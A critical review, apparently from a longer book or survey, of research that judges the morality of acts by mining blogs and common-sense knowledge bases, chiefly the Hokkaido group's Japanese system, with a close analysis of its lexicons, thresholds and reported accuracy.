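| Compared with "someone has killed a man" | Ten classes | Positive and negative only |
|---|---|---|
| "has killed mother" | 0 | 1.00 |
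| "to be fired" | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| "to fire somebody" | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "son marrying someone" | 0 | 0 |

The two killings now match perfectly, since all the listed emotions that have a polarity are negative for both. Firing somebody has 11 positive and 11 negative hits, which fits an act that people disagree about. But losing one's job is now almost the same as a killing, because polarity doesn't measure how serious an outcome is. It also doesn't separate being wronged from doing wrong. Komuda and his co-authors planned to consider each situation from the positions of the actor, the person affected and a spectator, which polarity alone can't do.

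Polarity is also easier to recognise than a particular emotion. Ptaszynski and colleagues tested their tagging program on 1,000 blog sentences that 42 ordinary people had labelled. It identified the class of emotion with 73.4% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 88.6% when it only had to classify the emotion as positive or negative and as active or passive. Adding a second program that reads Japanese emoticons raised these figures to 89.9% and 97.5%. Emoticons therefore carry much of the information about exactly what a blogger feels, which a lexicon of words misses.

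Even if the program gets the polarity right every time, it can rate an act as positive when there is nothing good about it. In the Ameba corpus, sentences with positive emotions outnumber those with negative ones by about 1.7 to 1, so an act that people write about in an average mood will come out as positive. In their 2016 paper, Rzepka and colleagues point to a related problem with "I saw a movie". A program that measures polarity will rate it as positive, but hardly anybody would congratulate the speaker.

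### Motives

How similar two acts are can also depend on why people do them. In 2013 Rzepka and Araki added a lexicon of motives based on the work of the psychologist William McDougall, who thought that instincts make people notice certain things, pursue certain goals and feel certain emotions. The lexicon has 184 phrases for fourteen instincts.

| Motive | Phrases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 21 | scared, run away |
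| Combat | 7 | furious, lose temper |
| Repulsion | 18 | disgusting, sickening |
| Parental protection | 12 | lovely, kind |
| Appeal for help | 13 | weak, hopeless |
| Mating | 10 | sexy, handsome |
| Curiosity | 8 | strange, want to know |
| Submission | 10 | ashamed, guilty |
| Assertion | 17 | satisfied, feeling good |
| Gregariousness | 16 | lonely, nostalgic |
| Food-seeking | 6 | tasty, want to eat |
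| Hoarding | 7 | want to own, want to collect |
| Construction | 20 | want to create, felt good to make |
| Laughter | 19 | funny, peaceful |

Many of these are emotion words that could equally well describe a result. The program distinguishes the two by position, looking for motives to the left of the act and consequences to the right. "Scared" therefore counts as a reason when it comes before the act and as an effect when it comes after.

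The 2016 tests give some support to this rule, at least for consequences. With one large polarity lexicon, words after the act led to a correct judgement in 83.3% of cases, and words before it in 66.7%. On a second set of acts, the figures were 63.5% and 53.7%. The words before an act may still be good evidence of motives, which these tests did not measure.

Some of the motives the program found were strange. It attributed cheating on a partner to the parental instinct, presumably because affectionate words appear in both contexts, and travelling by plane to repulsion. Rzepka and Araki suggest that disgust could explain flying a plane in a terrorist attack, which is possible, but repulsion isn't a sensible explanation for most flights.

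### Weights modelled on Bentham

If every matched word adds one point, a mild pleasure counts as much as an intense one. Bentham proposed measuring pleasure and pain along seven dimensions, a method known as the felicific calculus, and Rzepka and Araki outlined how a program could do this with sentences from blogs.

- Intensity: a word such as "very" before an outcome adds 0.5 to the hit, and one such as "a bit" subtracts 0.5. The program has 24 words of the first kind and 6 of the second.
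- Certainty: expressions such as "certainly", "probably" and "I hope" add or subtract 0.5.
- Duration: the program converts time expressions into days, so a whole year becomes 365.2425 and "from morning till evening" about 0.458.
- Propinquity, or how soon the outcome follows: the program has lists of words for "soon" and "later", but does not use them because the authors could not agree on how they should affect the score.
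- Fecundity and purity: the program would check whether a good state usually lasts or turns into its opposite.
- Extent: the number of people affected, which the authors planned to estimate from the text or by asking the user.

"Happy" thus scores 1 point, "very happy" 1.5 and "a bit happy" 0.5. If the weights for intensity and certainty are added together, "perhaps a bit happy" scores 0. Adding a fixed amount is also an odd way to treat certainty. An expected-value calculation normally multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability, so doubt about a death changes the result more than doubt about a stubbed toe. Here, doubt changes the score by 0.5 in both cases.

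A more basic problem is that the weights measure how emphatically people write, not how much an outcome matters. A blogger can write "very happy" about something as minor as a sandwich. Rzepka and Araki did not test whether the weights improved any result.

### The test on 127 phrases

Rzepka and Araki tested whether the program chose sensible categories. They searched the blog corpus for 127 phrases, using nine verb endings. The phrases were the earlier hundred plus everyday acts such as "keeping a pet".

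| What the program identified | Precision | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely motive | 75.0% | recall 53.5% |
| Emotional consequences | 78.2% | F-score 0.52 |
| Social consequences | 70.5% | F-score 0.48 |

The figures for motives exactly fit 51 correct answers out of 68. If those are the underlying counts, "recall" again means the share of phrases for which the program gave any answer, and its recall in the strict sense is 51 out of 127, or about 40%. The F-scores for consequences imply a recall of 0.39 for emotional ones and 0.36 for social ones. On any of these readings, the program failed to find a correct category for at least about half of the phrases.

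Rzepka and Araki excluded 11 phrases that describe states, such as "man is alive", which people don't have motives for, and 3 phrases with errors in Japanese. They then checked all 553 retrieved motives and found 77.8% of the categories correct.

Rzepka graded the motives himself, and he and Araki name no other judge for the consequences. This weakens the result considerably, because the right motive for an act is often a matter of opinion, as they acknowledge, and someone who designed the categories is likely to see why the program chose one of them. The test also didn't measure whether acts with the same categories are morally alike. It shows that the program could usually name a plausible outcome when it found one, which the method needs in order to work, but it doesn't show that the method works.

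### Lexicons learned from data

Researchers can also have a program learn from text which words indicate that an act is good or bad. Yamamoto and Hagiwara (2014), in *Moral Judgment System Using Evaluation Expressions*, began with an ordinary dictionary of positive and negative words. Their program looks for expressions that often occur together with these words in its training data, and keeps those with the highest scores. To judge a new sentence, it first shortens the sentence if it is long, because long sentences are harder to judge. It then calculates how often the sentence occurs together with the expressions it kept.

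The program also checks whether a sentence concerns morality before judging it. The 2010 Hokkaido program had no such step, which is why flowers could receive a reward. Yamamoto and Hagiwara compared their system with human judgements and report that it was effective.

Rzepka, Matsumoto and Araki found their own list of praise words too short. By their count it had only 14, all synonyms of the verb "praise". They therefore tried a polarity lexicon that other researchers had generated statistically, with 55,102 words scored from −1 to 1. Nearly 50,000 of the words had negative scores, including the word for "mom", so they used only the 3,000 most positive and the 3,000 most negative.

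They tested the lexicons on two sets of acts. For the first, a program paired verbs and nouns from the statistical lexicon, and three judges agreed on whether 54 of the resulting acts deserved praise. For the second, the same judges thought of 64 acts themselves, such as passing an exam or breaking a promise. Each cell below gives the share of correct answers and the number of acts for which the program found a match.

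| Lexicon | Generated acts (54) | Judges' own acts (64) | Judges' own acts, with category weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 83.3% of 54 | 63.5% of 52 | 88.5% of 52 |
| Nakamura's emotions | 66.7% of 42 | 84.4% of 45 | 94.0% of 50 |
| Social consequences | 58.8% of 17 | 84.6% of 39 | 90.0% of 50 |
| Emotions and social consequences | 68.9% of 45 | 90.9% of 44 | 94.0% of 50 |

The statistical lexicon did best on acts built from its own vocabulary and worst on acts that people had thought of. The acts people thought of are the better guide to everyday use, and on these even the lexicon of 134 social consequences gave a higher share of correct answers than the 6,000-word statistical lexicon. Combining emotional and social outcomes worked better than using either alone.

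The last column adds a learned component. Rzepka and colleagues used a Japanese thesaurus that sorts 32,600 words into categories to find which categories appeared more often in sentences about praiseworthy acts than in sentences about other acts. Words from those categories then also affected the score. Without any of the lexicons, the category weights gave 92.0% correct answers on the judges' own acts.

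This result probably overstates the program's accuracy. The researchers counted the categories in sentences about the acts that the judges had labelled, tried different sets of weights and chose the most accurate combination. They do not mention testing it on separate acts. Some of what the program learned also looks accidental. Helping and rescuing is a reasonable sign of a praiseworthy act, but the signs of an act that deserves no praise included birds, roads and bridges, as well as respecting, thanking and trusting. The improvement may well disappear with new acts. Even at 94.0%, the program was right about only 47 of the 64 acts, or 73%, because it gave no answer for 14.

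A learned lexicon can thus pick up incidental differences between small sets of sentences, and these are harder to notice in a longer lexicon. A reader can check a list of 134 praise and punishment words in a few minutes. Rzepka and Araki later moved beyond lexicon lookup. Hokkaido University lists papers they wrote from 2022 and 2024 on consequences that a program generates.

### Word lists for moral language

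Other lexicons record which values people appeal to, regardless of what an act led to. The best known is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which sorts English words by values such as care, fairness and loyalty. Researchers have since produced larger versions and one for Japanese. If a writer calls an act "cruel", the word counts as a hit under harm even if the act had no consequences. Such a list could help with acts whose consequences people rarely describe, but only if writers have already judged those acts.

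In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) use a lexicon only to find passages and leave the judgement to people. They study moralizations, arguments that appeal to a moral value to support a demand. They started with 130 German words such as "freedom", "fairness" and "guilt", added words that tend to occur with them, and cleaned the list by hand. The resulting dictionary, DIMI, has 3,000 entries. They used it to retrieve five-sentence passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, court reports and letters to the editor.

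The German corpus contains 11,503 passages, most of which are not moralizations. A politician's complaint that the mayor ignores child poverty is a moralization, but a report that researchers have collected data on child poverty is not, although it contains the same moral term. Moralizations make up 18% of the passages in the training and development sets and 45% in the test set. The test set's share is higher mainly because three experts rechecked passages that annotators had labelled neutral and found another 278 moralizations.

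A consequence lexicon runs the same risk when it counts every "arrest" that follows a mention of theft, since the sentence may describe a film or deny that anybody was arrested. The if-forms reduce this risk by requiring a grammatical link between the act and what follows, which Becker and colleagues do not require of their passages. But the link can't show whether the writer approves of the outcome. In 47% of the moralizations, the writer doesn't state the demand and readers have to infer it, for example from a statement that women still earn less than men although the constitution guarantees equality.

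## From a new query to a verdict, and how often it agreed with people

Once a lexicon labels outcomes as good or bad, a program can reach a verdict by counting them. It must first select the sentences, and the words in them, that are evidence about the act, which is harder than counting. Rzepka and Araki give the fullest account of these steps in their 2015 paper, which describes a program that searches the Ameba blog corpus.

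### The 2015 algorithm

Suppose that somebody enters *okane wo nusumu*, "stealing money".

1. The program splits the query into a noun (*okane*, "money"), a particle (*wo*, which marks the object) and a verb (*nusumu*, "steal"). It does this with MeCab, a standard tool for dividing Japanese text into words.
2. It puts the verb into 15 if-forms, some of them in the past tense, and adds each one to the noun and particle. Two of the results are *okane wo nusumu to* and *okane wo nusundara*, which both mean roughly "if one steals money".
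3. It searches the corpus for each of the 15 phrases exactly as written and takes up to 100 snippets for each, or at most 1,500 in total.
4. It cleans the snippets. Emoticons become full stops, because Japanese bloggers often end sentences with them. The program drops sentences that contain explanations in brackets, and sentences shorter than 30 or longer than 250 bytes. A Japanese character usually takes up two or three bytes, so the shortest permitted sentence has about 10 to 15 characters.
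5. A second tool, ASA, divides each remaining sentence into chunks according to their role, such as who did something or what they did it to.
6. The program looks for lexicon words, but counts them only if they come after the verb in its if-form.
7. If the chunk with the lexicon word also contains a negation, the program ignores the sentence. If one blog entry repeats exactly the same sentence, the program processes it once.
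8. It adds up the positive and negative matches and compares the totals.

This version uses 258 keywords, and a verdict takes 4.38 seconds on average.

Several of these steps remove good evidence along with the noise. The program searches for the whole query as a single phrase, so a long query finds nothing. It also misses sentences where the blogger left out the particle *wo*, as people often do in casual Japanese. Turning emoticons into full stops helps separate sentences but removes clues to what bloggers feel. The program also discards "If you steal money, nobody will praise you" because it contains a negation, even though it is plainly a warning.

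The group had earlier planned to include an actor in the query. *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances* (Rzepka, Masui and Araki, 2009) describes a program that takes an actor, an object and an action. It searches for the object with the action, the actor with the action, and all three together. Besides emotion words, it counts expressions of permission and duty such as "not allowed" and "should". The paper reports no accuracy for the program's verdicts. The 2015 experiments mostly used acts with an object but no actor, and the missing actor contributed to one of the program's worst errors.

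### What 18 matches can prove

The program labels an act immoral if the share of negative matches is high enough, moral if the share of positive matches is high enough, and ambiguous otherwise. In earlier work, the group set the limits at one third and two thirds. In 2015 Rzepka and Araki found that 40% and 60% worked slightly better. The following table applies both pairs of limits to an invented query with 18 matches.

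| Negative matches | Share | Limits of 40% and 60% | Limits of one third and two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 18 | 72% | immoral | immoral |
| 11 of 18 | 61% | immoral | ambiguous |
| 9 of 18 | 50% | ambiguous | ambiguous |
| 7 of 18 | 39% | moral | ambiguous |
| 5 of 18 | 28% | moral | moral |

For a robot, the fourth row matters more than the second. In their 2014 paper, Rzepka and Araki say that the program should avoid an act when opinions about it are fairly evenly divided, so a verdict of either "immoral" or "ambiguous" would stop the robot. With 7 negative matches, however, the robot would go ahead under the narrower limits but not under the wider ones.

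Neither rule takes account of how many matches there are. Thirteen of 18 and 1,300 of 1,800 give the same verdict, although the first could easily have come out differently with another sample of blogs. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical estimate, shows by how much. If *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of matches, the limits of the 95% interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

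For 13 negative outcomes in 18 matches, this gives 0.683 ± 0.192, so the true share of negative outcomes in such text could be anywhere from about 49% to 88%. If the observed share stayed at 72%, the program would need about 62 matches for the whole interval to lie above 60%, and about 277 for it to lie above two thirds. Komuda and colleagues found only nine emotion words for "stealing money", even though they searched Yahoo! Japan, which covered far more text than the blog corpus.

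Even this interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the matches were independent. Two matches may come from the same sentence, or from bloggers commenting on the same news story. A simple improvement would be to give a verdict only when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit. The program would then answer far fewer queries, and it already left many unanswered.

### Seven students and 72 acts

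Rzepka and Araki carried out their first systematic comparison with human judgements in 2012. They started from the hundred queries of the 2010 experiment and removed near-duplicates, such as killing two, three or four people, and most statements without moral content, such as "the earth turns". Seven Japanese students, six men and one woman aged 22 to 29, rated the remaining 72 acts from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical). They could also mark an act as dependent on context. An act counted as immoral if its average rating was below −2.5, moral if it was above +2.5, and ambiguous otherwise.

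The students held directly opposite opinions about only two acts, taking revenge and going to a love hotel. This does not show that they agreed more than a group of men in the earlier survey, who agreed completely on about 11% of the answers, because the two results use different standards. Two people who rate an act −1 and −5 do not hold opposite opinions, but they do not agree completely either.

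The students also approached the task differently. Some considered driving a car moral because it is useful and enjoyable, while others thought of the accidents it can cause. Some marked eating a pig as ambiguous because some people consider it wrong. An average of such answers combines what the students believe with what they think others believe.

Only 30.5% of the acts came out as ambiguous, fewer than the researchers had expected. The choice of acts may explain this, since the list included kidnapping a child, causing a war and driving after drinking. That choice also makes the program's scores harder to interpret, because if most of the unambiguous acts were immoral, a program that always answered "immoral" might have done nearly as well as the search-engine version. Rzepka and Araki do not say how many acts fell into each group.

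| Version tested in 2012 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Yahoo! Japan, all acts it could judge | 55.1% |
| Yahoo! Japan, only acts that the blog version could also judge | 62.5% |
| Blog corpus, 145 frequent emotion expressions | 77% |
| Blog corpus, social consequences | 70.3% |
| Blog corpus, all 1,677 emotion expressions | 40.7% |

The first two rows describe the same program. Its accuracy rose by more than seven points only because the researchers left out acts for which the blog version found nothing. This omission can account for about a third of the gap between 55.1% and 77%. Acts that many people blog about are probably easier for any program to judge.

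The blog versions in this test did not use if-forms. To find more sentences, Rzepka and Araki cut the verb to its stem, so that *taberu* ("eat") became *tabe*. This doubled the number of acts for which the program found something. But *tabe* also begins *tabenai* ("doesn't eat"), and a search for it returns sentences unrelated to the results of eating. The 2015 paper reports that the method increased the number of explicit errors, which are verdicts opposite to those of most raters.

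Adding about 1,500 old and rare expressions nearly halved the accuracy (last row of the table). Expressions that bloggers never use would have had little effect, so some of the entries must have matched often, and wrongly. Rzepka and Araki later mention removing Chinese characters that had caused problems. A short entry, perhaps one character long, probably also matched inside longer words with unrelated meanings.

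The seven-point difference between emotional and social consequences is much less informative. The blog version could judge fewer acts than the search-engine version, which judged about 50, so the difference represents three or four acts at most. Rzepka and Araki found that when one lexicon gave no verdict, the other very often did, which is a better reason for keeping both than either percentage.

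In 2014 they reported 77.8% accuracy for their approach, citing another of their conference papers from 2012, and attributed most of the failures to missing context. The 2014 paper describes a program that outputs a score from −5 to +5, like the students' scale. But the 2012 and 2015 tests used only the three verdicts, so they do not show whether the program can tell a serious wrong from a minor one.

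### Fewer opposite verdicts

The 2015 program brought back the if-forms and added the rules about negation, repeated sentences and word order. Rzepka and Araki mainly wanted to reduce explicit errors. They also wanted to test more acts, so they asked two information science students, both 23, to think of new ones and rate each other's lists. Adding the earlier acts, now numbering 68, produced sets of 127 and 207 acts.

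The larger sets may not be better evidence, because only one person rated each of the 139 new acts, whereas seven people had rated each of the original ones. The two students had also seen the original list and often varied its entries. They turned "eating a cow" into "eating beef", which bloggers do write about, but they also combined it with "driving a car" to get "eating a car".

Rzepka and Araki scored the verdicts in three ways. The table shows the points for an act that most raters considered immoral.

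| Program's verdict | Strict | Semi-strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| immoral | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ambiguous | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| moral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The half point is meant to reflect that "ambiguous" is a smaller mistake than "moral", but it also rewards a program for avoiding definite verdicts. In the 2012 survey, 30.5% of the acts were ambiguous. A program that called every act ambiguous would get a full point for those and half a point for the rest, for a semi-strict score of about 65%. Its loose score would be 100%, and it would never make an explicit error. A low number of explicit errors therefore means little without knowing how often the program gave a definite verdict.

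The same problem affects the choice of limits. Rzepka and Araki tried five pairs, from 49% and 51%, which leave almost no room for ambiguity, to 20% and 80%, under which even 13 negative matches out of 18 would count as ambiguous. Wider margins reduced the explicit errors. The limits of 40% and 60% gave the best precision under strict and semi-strict scoring, but the researchers did not consider the differences large and wanted to repeat the test with more acts and raters.

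They also tried counting lexicon words in the sentences before and after the one containing the act. In the two smaller sets, using both sentences helped keep precision relatively high. With all 207 acts the advantage was less clear, and they chose to use only the following sentence. The good results with preceding sentences surprised them and gave them the idea of looking there for people's intentions.

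They chose these settings on the same acts they used to measure performance. This tends to make the results look better than they would on new acts, because some settings will suit a particular list by chance.

The final comparison again used the 68 original acts and the limits of one third and two thirds. The F-score fell from 0.467 for the 2012 blog version to 0.445, but explicit errors also fell, from six to two. The new version's verdicts on those six acts were all correct or semi-correct, and its two explicit errors were on other acts.

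Avoiding opposite verdicts is the right priority for a machine that may act on them, but there is only weak evidence that the new version does this better. Of the eight explicit errors that only one version made, the old version made six and the new one made two. If both were equally prone to such errors, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 29% of the time, as with eight coin tosses. The new version may also have labeled some of the old version's six errors "ambiguous" rather than getting them right.

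It is also hard to tell which change helped, because Rzepka and Araki had revised the lexicon as well as the search rules. For example, they added "being killed" because it matches more sentences than "being executed". This made the lexicon more useful but weakened its connection with Kohlberg's theory of moral development, since execution is a punishment, whereas someone can be killed without anyone having judged their actions.

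The paper does not report how many of the six errors were good acts judged immoral, which would make a robot unhelpful, and how many were immoral acts judged good, which might make it dangerous.

### Conception, war and a president

The two new explicit errors were "preventing conception" and "preventing a war". Rzepka and Araki traced both to the sentences behind the verdicts.

Most of the bloggers who described the consequences of preventing conception were writing about their pets. The program had found the right phrase and real reports of what followed, but reports about pets don't help a person decide about contraception.

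The 2009 program checked whether an actor was a human, an animal or a thing. It searched Google for "[the actor] has lied", which people write about humans, and "to keep [the actor]", which they write about animals. If one of these phrases had more than 20 hits, the program gave the actor the matching label. Otherwise it called the actor a thing. The method was right for 60% of humans, 70% of things and 90% of animals. A similar check on the retrieved sentences might have removed some of the pets, but it would have failed wherever the blogger used the pet's name or left out the subject, as is common in Japanese. Rzepka and Araki hope to identify who does what to whom with ASA, though they still found its output too noisy. They also think three categories would be too few, since people do not value a stranger as they value their own mother.

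"Preventing a war" failed for two other reasons. The program had found few sentences, and one of them said that to prevent wars it is not enough to tell children that war is a misery and a tragedy. The program counted "misery" and "tragedy" as bad consequences of preventing war, which was enough to make the total negative. It made this mistake because one of the 15 if-forms, *tame*, can mean either "because of" or "in order to", and here it meant "in order to".

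Rzepka and Araki suggest ignoring sentences that contain quotations for now and examining how well each if-form performs. Counting at most one match per sentence would also help, because the program counts words, so one emphatic writer can outweigh another who reports a single good result.

The program found no lexicon words for "killing a president", so it gave no verdict, and the case did not count as an explicit error. Rzepka and Araki propose searching for synonyms of "president", or running a second search using pieces of the retrieved sentences as queries. For instance, if a blogger mentions shooting the head of state, the program could look up what follows a shooting. Each further search brings in more text, but that text is less closely related to the original act.

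When the program gives no verdict, a robot must still either obey the order or refuse it. Refusing by default is safe but would often make the robot useless, while obeying by default could lead it to carry out orders as bad as killing a president. Rzepka and Araki call low recall one of the biggest drawbacks of their system for use in conversation, where a user may ask about anything.

### Adding the circumstances

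Some mistakes would remain even if the program found plenty of text and analyzed it correctly. Rzepka and Araki give the example of "selling one's body". Somebody may do this to become a Hollywood star or to feed her children, and most people would judge the two cases differently. The phrase does not include the reason, so neither the program nor a human rater can take it into account. Rzepka and Araki suggest giving raters very short stories instead of phrases, but the program would then have to search for stories too.

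In *Global Brain That Makes You Think Twice*, Rzepka, Mazur and colleagues (2016) report that they were adding reasons to the program's evidence, so that hitting somebody in self-defence would not count the same as hitting somebody without cause. Rzepka and Araki (2017), in *What People Say?*, call their approach "web-based casuistry". Casuistry is the practice of settling moral questions by comparing them with particular cases rather than applying a general principle. The name fits how the program collects its evidence better than how it reaches a verdict. A casuist asks which earlier case is most like the new one and whether the differences matter. The 2015 program gives every retrieved sentence the same weight, however similar its case is to the new one.

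Later the group tried to supply the missing circumstances. Rzepka (2022), in *Development of a System for Collecting Context Data*, describes using BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, to fill in details such as who hits somebody and where. A filter then checked the results against word categories and text from the web. The system and human judges agreed fairly well on some of the resulting situations, but many of the details were odd. They included wrestlers and dungeons, which are much more common in online text than in most people's lives.

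Rzepka therefore recruited paid volunteers online to fill the gaps in simple Japanese sentences so that each one sounded either safe or dangerous. A second group rated how dangerous the completed sentences were. This produced 21,592 sentences for testing whether a program can detect when a small change of circumstances makes an act dangerous. Others wrote 8,800 five-sentence stories. These collections measure danger, which is easier to agree on than morality. They also depend on people writing examples on request, which web mining was meant to avoid.

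### Chinese and English

If most people in a culture know what usually follows an act, the same method should work in other languages. Rzepka and Araki (2018) extended the program to Chinese and English in *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition*, hoping eventually to find out whether a machine could acquire moral rules that hold across cultures.

In his 2022 grant report, Rzepka writes that the Chinese and English systems each agreed with human judges more than 65% of the time, compared with 85% for the Japanese system. He points out that the Chinese and English systems did not use sophisticated language processing. He also writes that the lexicons were more precise than a language model prompted without examples, but had low recall and could not handle richer descriptions.

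The Japanese program may have scored higher because the group had spent more than ten years adapting it. Its emotion lexicon was made for Japanese, and its search depends on the if-forms, verb endings that English and Chinese lack. English uses separate words such as "if" and "because", which may stand far from the verb. The Japanese list may also have been easier, since the report doesn't name the acts or give the number of judges for any of the three languages. These figures therefore don't show that Japanese people agree more with one another or that Japanese blogs are better evidence.

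Agreement of more than 65% would be encouraging for a first attempt if the test had three possible verdicts. If it had only two, guessing would already score about 50% on a balanced list, and always answering "bad" would score higher than that on a list of mostly bad acts.

### Why the accuracies do not show a trend

The group's results of 55.1%, 77.8%, 85% and 94% do not show steady progress. The 94%, which Rzepka and colleagues reported for recognising praiseworthy acts, is from 2016, while the 85% is from the grant report of 2022. More importantly, the 2016 task had two possible answers instead of three, and "eating bread" and "stealing" would both be correctly labelled as undeserving of praise.

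The largest distortion comes from the acts that a program leaves out. The 2012 test allows a rough check. Although that paper speaks of 72 acts, its figures for the search engine exactly fit 27 correct verdicts out of 49 for a list of 68, the number that the 2015 paper gives. Twenty-seven of 49 is 55.1%, and 49 of 68 is 72%, the share of acts for which the program found anything. If these are the true counts, its F-score was

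2 × 27 / (49 + 68) ≈ 0.46

The blog version had an F-score of 0.467, which Rzepka and Araki describe as only minimally better than with Yahoo!. This supports the reconstruction. Moving to blogs raised the share of correct answers from 55.1% to as much as 77% but hardly changed the F-score. The blog version made fewer mistakes mainly because it gave fewer verdicts. If its precision was about 0.77, the F-score implies that it found the right verdict for roughly a third of the acts, compared with 40% for the Yahoo! version.

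Which version is better depends on its use. Precision matters more for a program that warns a writer about a message, because it doesn't need to give a verdict on most messages. A household robot that must check every order needs an answer for nearly all of them. To show progress for either use, the group would have had to run every version on the same acts, with the same raters and scoring, and choose its settings on a separate list of acts. The 2015 comparison on 68 acts comes closest to this, and the newer program had the lower F-score.

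## The case for collecting norms in advance

The 2015 Hokkaido program misjudged "preventing conception" because most of the sentences it had found were about pets. Rzepka and Araki discovered this only when they went back to those sentences after the wrong verdict, and by then a household robot might already have acted on the verdict. Researchers who collect norms in advance hope to catch such mistakes earlier by gathering statements, checking them and storing them in a fixed form before anyone asks a question. If a statement is wrong, they can delete it once and it will not affect any later verdict.

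Collecting norms in advance also allows the use of general rules. The Hokkaido program had nothing to count for "killing a president", but a single stored rule against killing people would cover the case, provided the program can infer that a president is a person. But a store contains only what somebody thought to add or extract, so a lot depends on how the program handles a query that matches no entry.

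### Facts from volunteers

Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab that ran from 1999 to 2016, asked visitors to its website to type in everyday facts. More than 15,000 people contributed over a million facts in English. They first wrote free sentences and later filled in templates, which a program can process more easily. Some of the statements describe outcomes, such as "Getting into a car wreck makes one angry". The Hokkaido programs search blogs for the same kind of information, but Open Mind's contributors stated it on purpose, so it is less likely to come from a film or a game review.

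ConceptNet turns such sentences into triples, each made up of a term, a relation and another term. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, give the example "a dog has a tail", which becomes

(dog, HasA, tail)

Their version has 36 core relations, including UsedFor, Causes, HasPrerequisite and MotivatedByGoal. None is specifically for right and wrong. To judge theft, a program could follow the Causes links from "steal" and look up the results in a consequence lexicon, as the Hokkaido method does in its last step.

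To look up a phrase in ConceptNet, a program puts the words in lower case and joins them with underscores, so "United States" becomes *united_states*. If no term matches exactly, the lookup finds nothing. "Drive" and "driving" are separate terms, but a program can get from one to the other through a FormOf link. The different meanings of a word such as "lead" usually share one entry. Speer and colleagues also used ConceptNet to improve word embeddings, which a program could use to find a term related to a missing phrase. In their tests, however, they had to treat any word outside the vocabulary as unrelated to everything else.

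ConceptNet 5.5 has more than 21 million links, but 18.1 million of them come from Wiktionary, a dictionary. Romero and colleagues later counted only the English common-sense statements and found about 215,000, an average of 5.2 per subject. Rzepka and Araki considered 90 entries for restaurants far too few, yet 90 is many times that average, so most other subjects must have had even fewer. The two counts are from different years and may not define an entry in the same way, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

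### Turning questions into statements

Romero and colleagues tried to combine the coverage of the web with the quality of ConceptNet. Their system, Quasimodo, extracts statements from questions people ask online.

1. The program types a beginning such as "why do cats" into Google or Bing and records the suggested completions. It continues with "why do cats a", "why do cats b" and so on until the search engine offers fewer than five. Together with posts from four question forums, this gave the researchers about 20 million questions.
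2. It rewrites each question as a statement. "Why are chimpanzees endangered" becomes "chimpanzees are endangered".
3. It splits the statement into subject, predicate and object, and puts nouns in the singular and verbs in the infinitive. It stores negations and words such as "often" separately. About 2.3 million triples remain after this step.
4. It checks how often the parts of each triple occur together in Wikipedia, Google Books, search results and image tags. A classifier trained on 700 hand-labelled triples turns these frequencies into a plausibility score.
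5. It ranks the triples and groups those that say much the same thing.

The ranking uses two measures. Typicality is a triple's plausibility score divided by the total score of all triples about the same subject. Saliency is the same score divided by the total for all triples with the same predicate and object. For example, if "lion hunts zebra" scores 0.4, all triples about lions total 2.0, and all triples about hunting zebras total 0.5, then the typicality is 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2 and the saliency is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Hunting zebras is a small part of what people ask about lions, but anyone who hears of an animal hunting zebras will probably think of a lion.

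The classifier had a precision of only 61%. To avoid losing good triples, the researchers did not use it to reject any, and relied on the ranking to push the bad ones down. Crowd workers then rated statements about 50 popular animals and 50 popular occupations. When ranked by typicality, Quasimodo's statements were nearly as good as ConceptNet's. But the rated statements came from the top five for each subject, and Quasimodo has an average of 28 per subject, so the test provides little evidence about the quality of the rest.

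Grouping paraphrases is hard because a word can mean different things with different subjects. "Attack", for example, means something different when predators attack prey than when students attack problems. The program therefore groups predicates and subject–object pairs at the same time and allows a word to belong to several groups. This works well for animals that croak or quack at night. For students and classes, however, one group contains "misbehave in", "sleep in" and "skip" alongside "be quiet in" and "be prepared for". The grouping is reasonable as a description, since these all describe students in class, but a moral system would also need to separate what students do from what they ought to do, which the method does not do.

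Acts are also hard to find in a store organised by subject. Quasimodo discards every triple whose subject is not on a list of about 120,000 terms, taken from ConceptNet and a dictionary of nouns. "Stealing money" may well not be on the list, in which case a program would have to look under "thief" or "money", where there may be nothing relevant.

Quasimodo records where its statements came from. *Commonsense Knowledge Base Construction in the Age of Big Data* (2021) describes a demonstration in which users can follow a statement from the source text through validation to its final rank. The same paper presents Dice, which compares candidate statements with one another and looks for the scores that least violate 17 kinds of consistency constraint. A program that searches the live web for one act at a time can't make such comparisons because it doesn't have the other statements.

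### Customs from eight billion sentences

Most common-sense collections present their statements as true everywhere. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) describes CANDLE, a system that collects statements about particular groups, covering 272 places, 14 religions and 100 occupations. One such statement is that lawyers wear suits to look professional. The table shows how CANDLE processes the sentences about food in 196 countries.

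| Step | What the program does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Input | reads a cleaned collection of English web pages | 8 billion sentences |
| 1 | keeps sentences that mention a country or its people | 300 million sentences |
| 2 | drops personal experiences and single events | 13 million sentences |
| 3 | keeps sentences about food | 769,000 sentences |
| 4 | groups sentences with the same meaning | 42,000 groups |
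| 5 | picks out the main terms of each group | 42,000 groups, with 12,400 terms |
| 6 | ranks the groups and removes noise | 8,800 groups |

In its second step, CANDLE uses an adapted set of 27 hand-written rules to keep only sentences in which the writer has already generalised. "Germans like their currywurst" passes, whereas "I visited Germany to eat currywurst" does not. The Hokkaido programs, by contrast, depend on bloggers who describe what happened to them. CANDLE's filter removes a lot of noise, but it also means relying on writers' opinions about what Germans do rather than on reports by Germans.

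In the third step, the program uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. It uses the model to estimate how likely each sentence is to imply "This text is about food" and rejects sentences that are too likely to be about something else, such as politics or business. In the fourth step, it compares embeddings to group paraphrases, and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, writes a one-sentence summary of each group.

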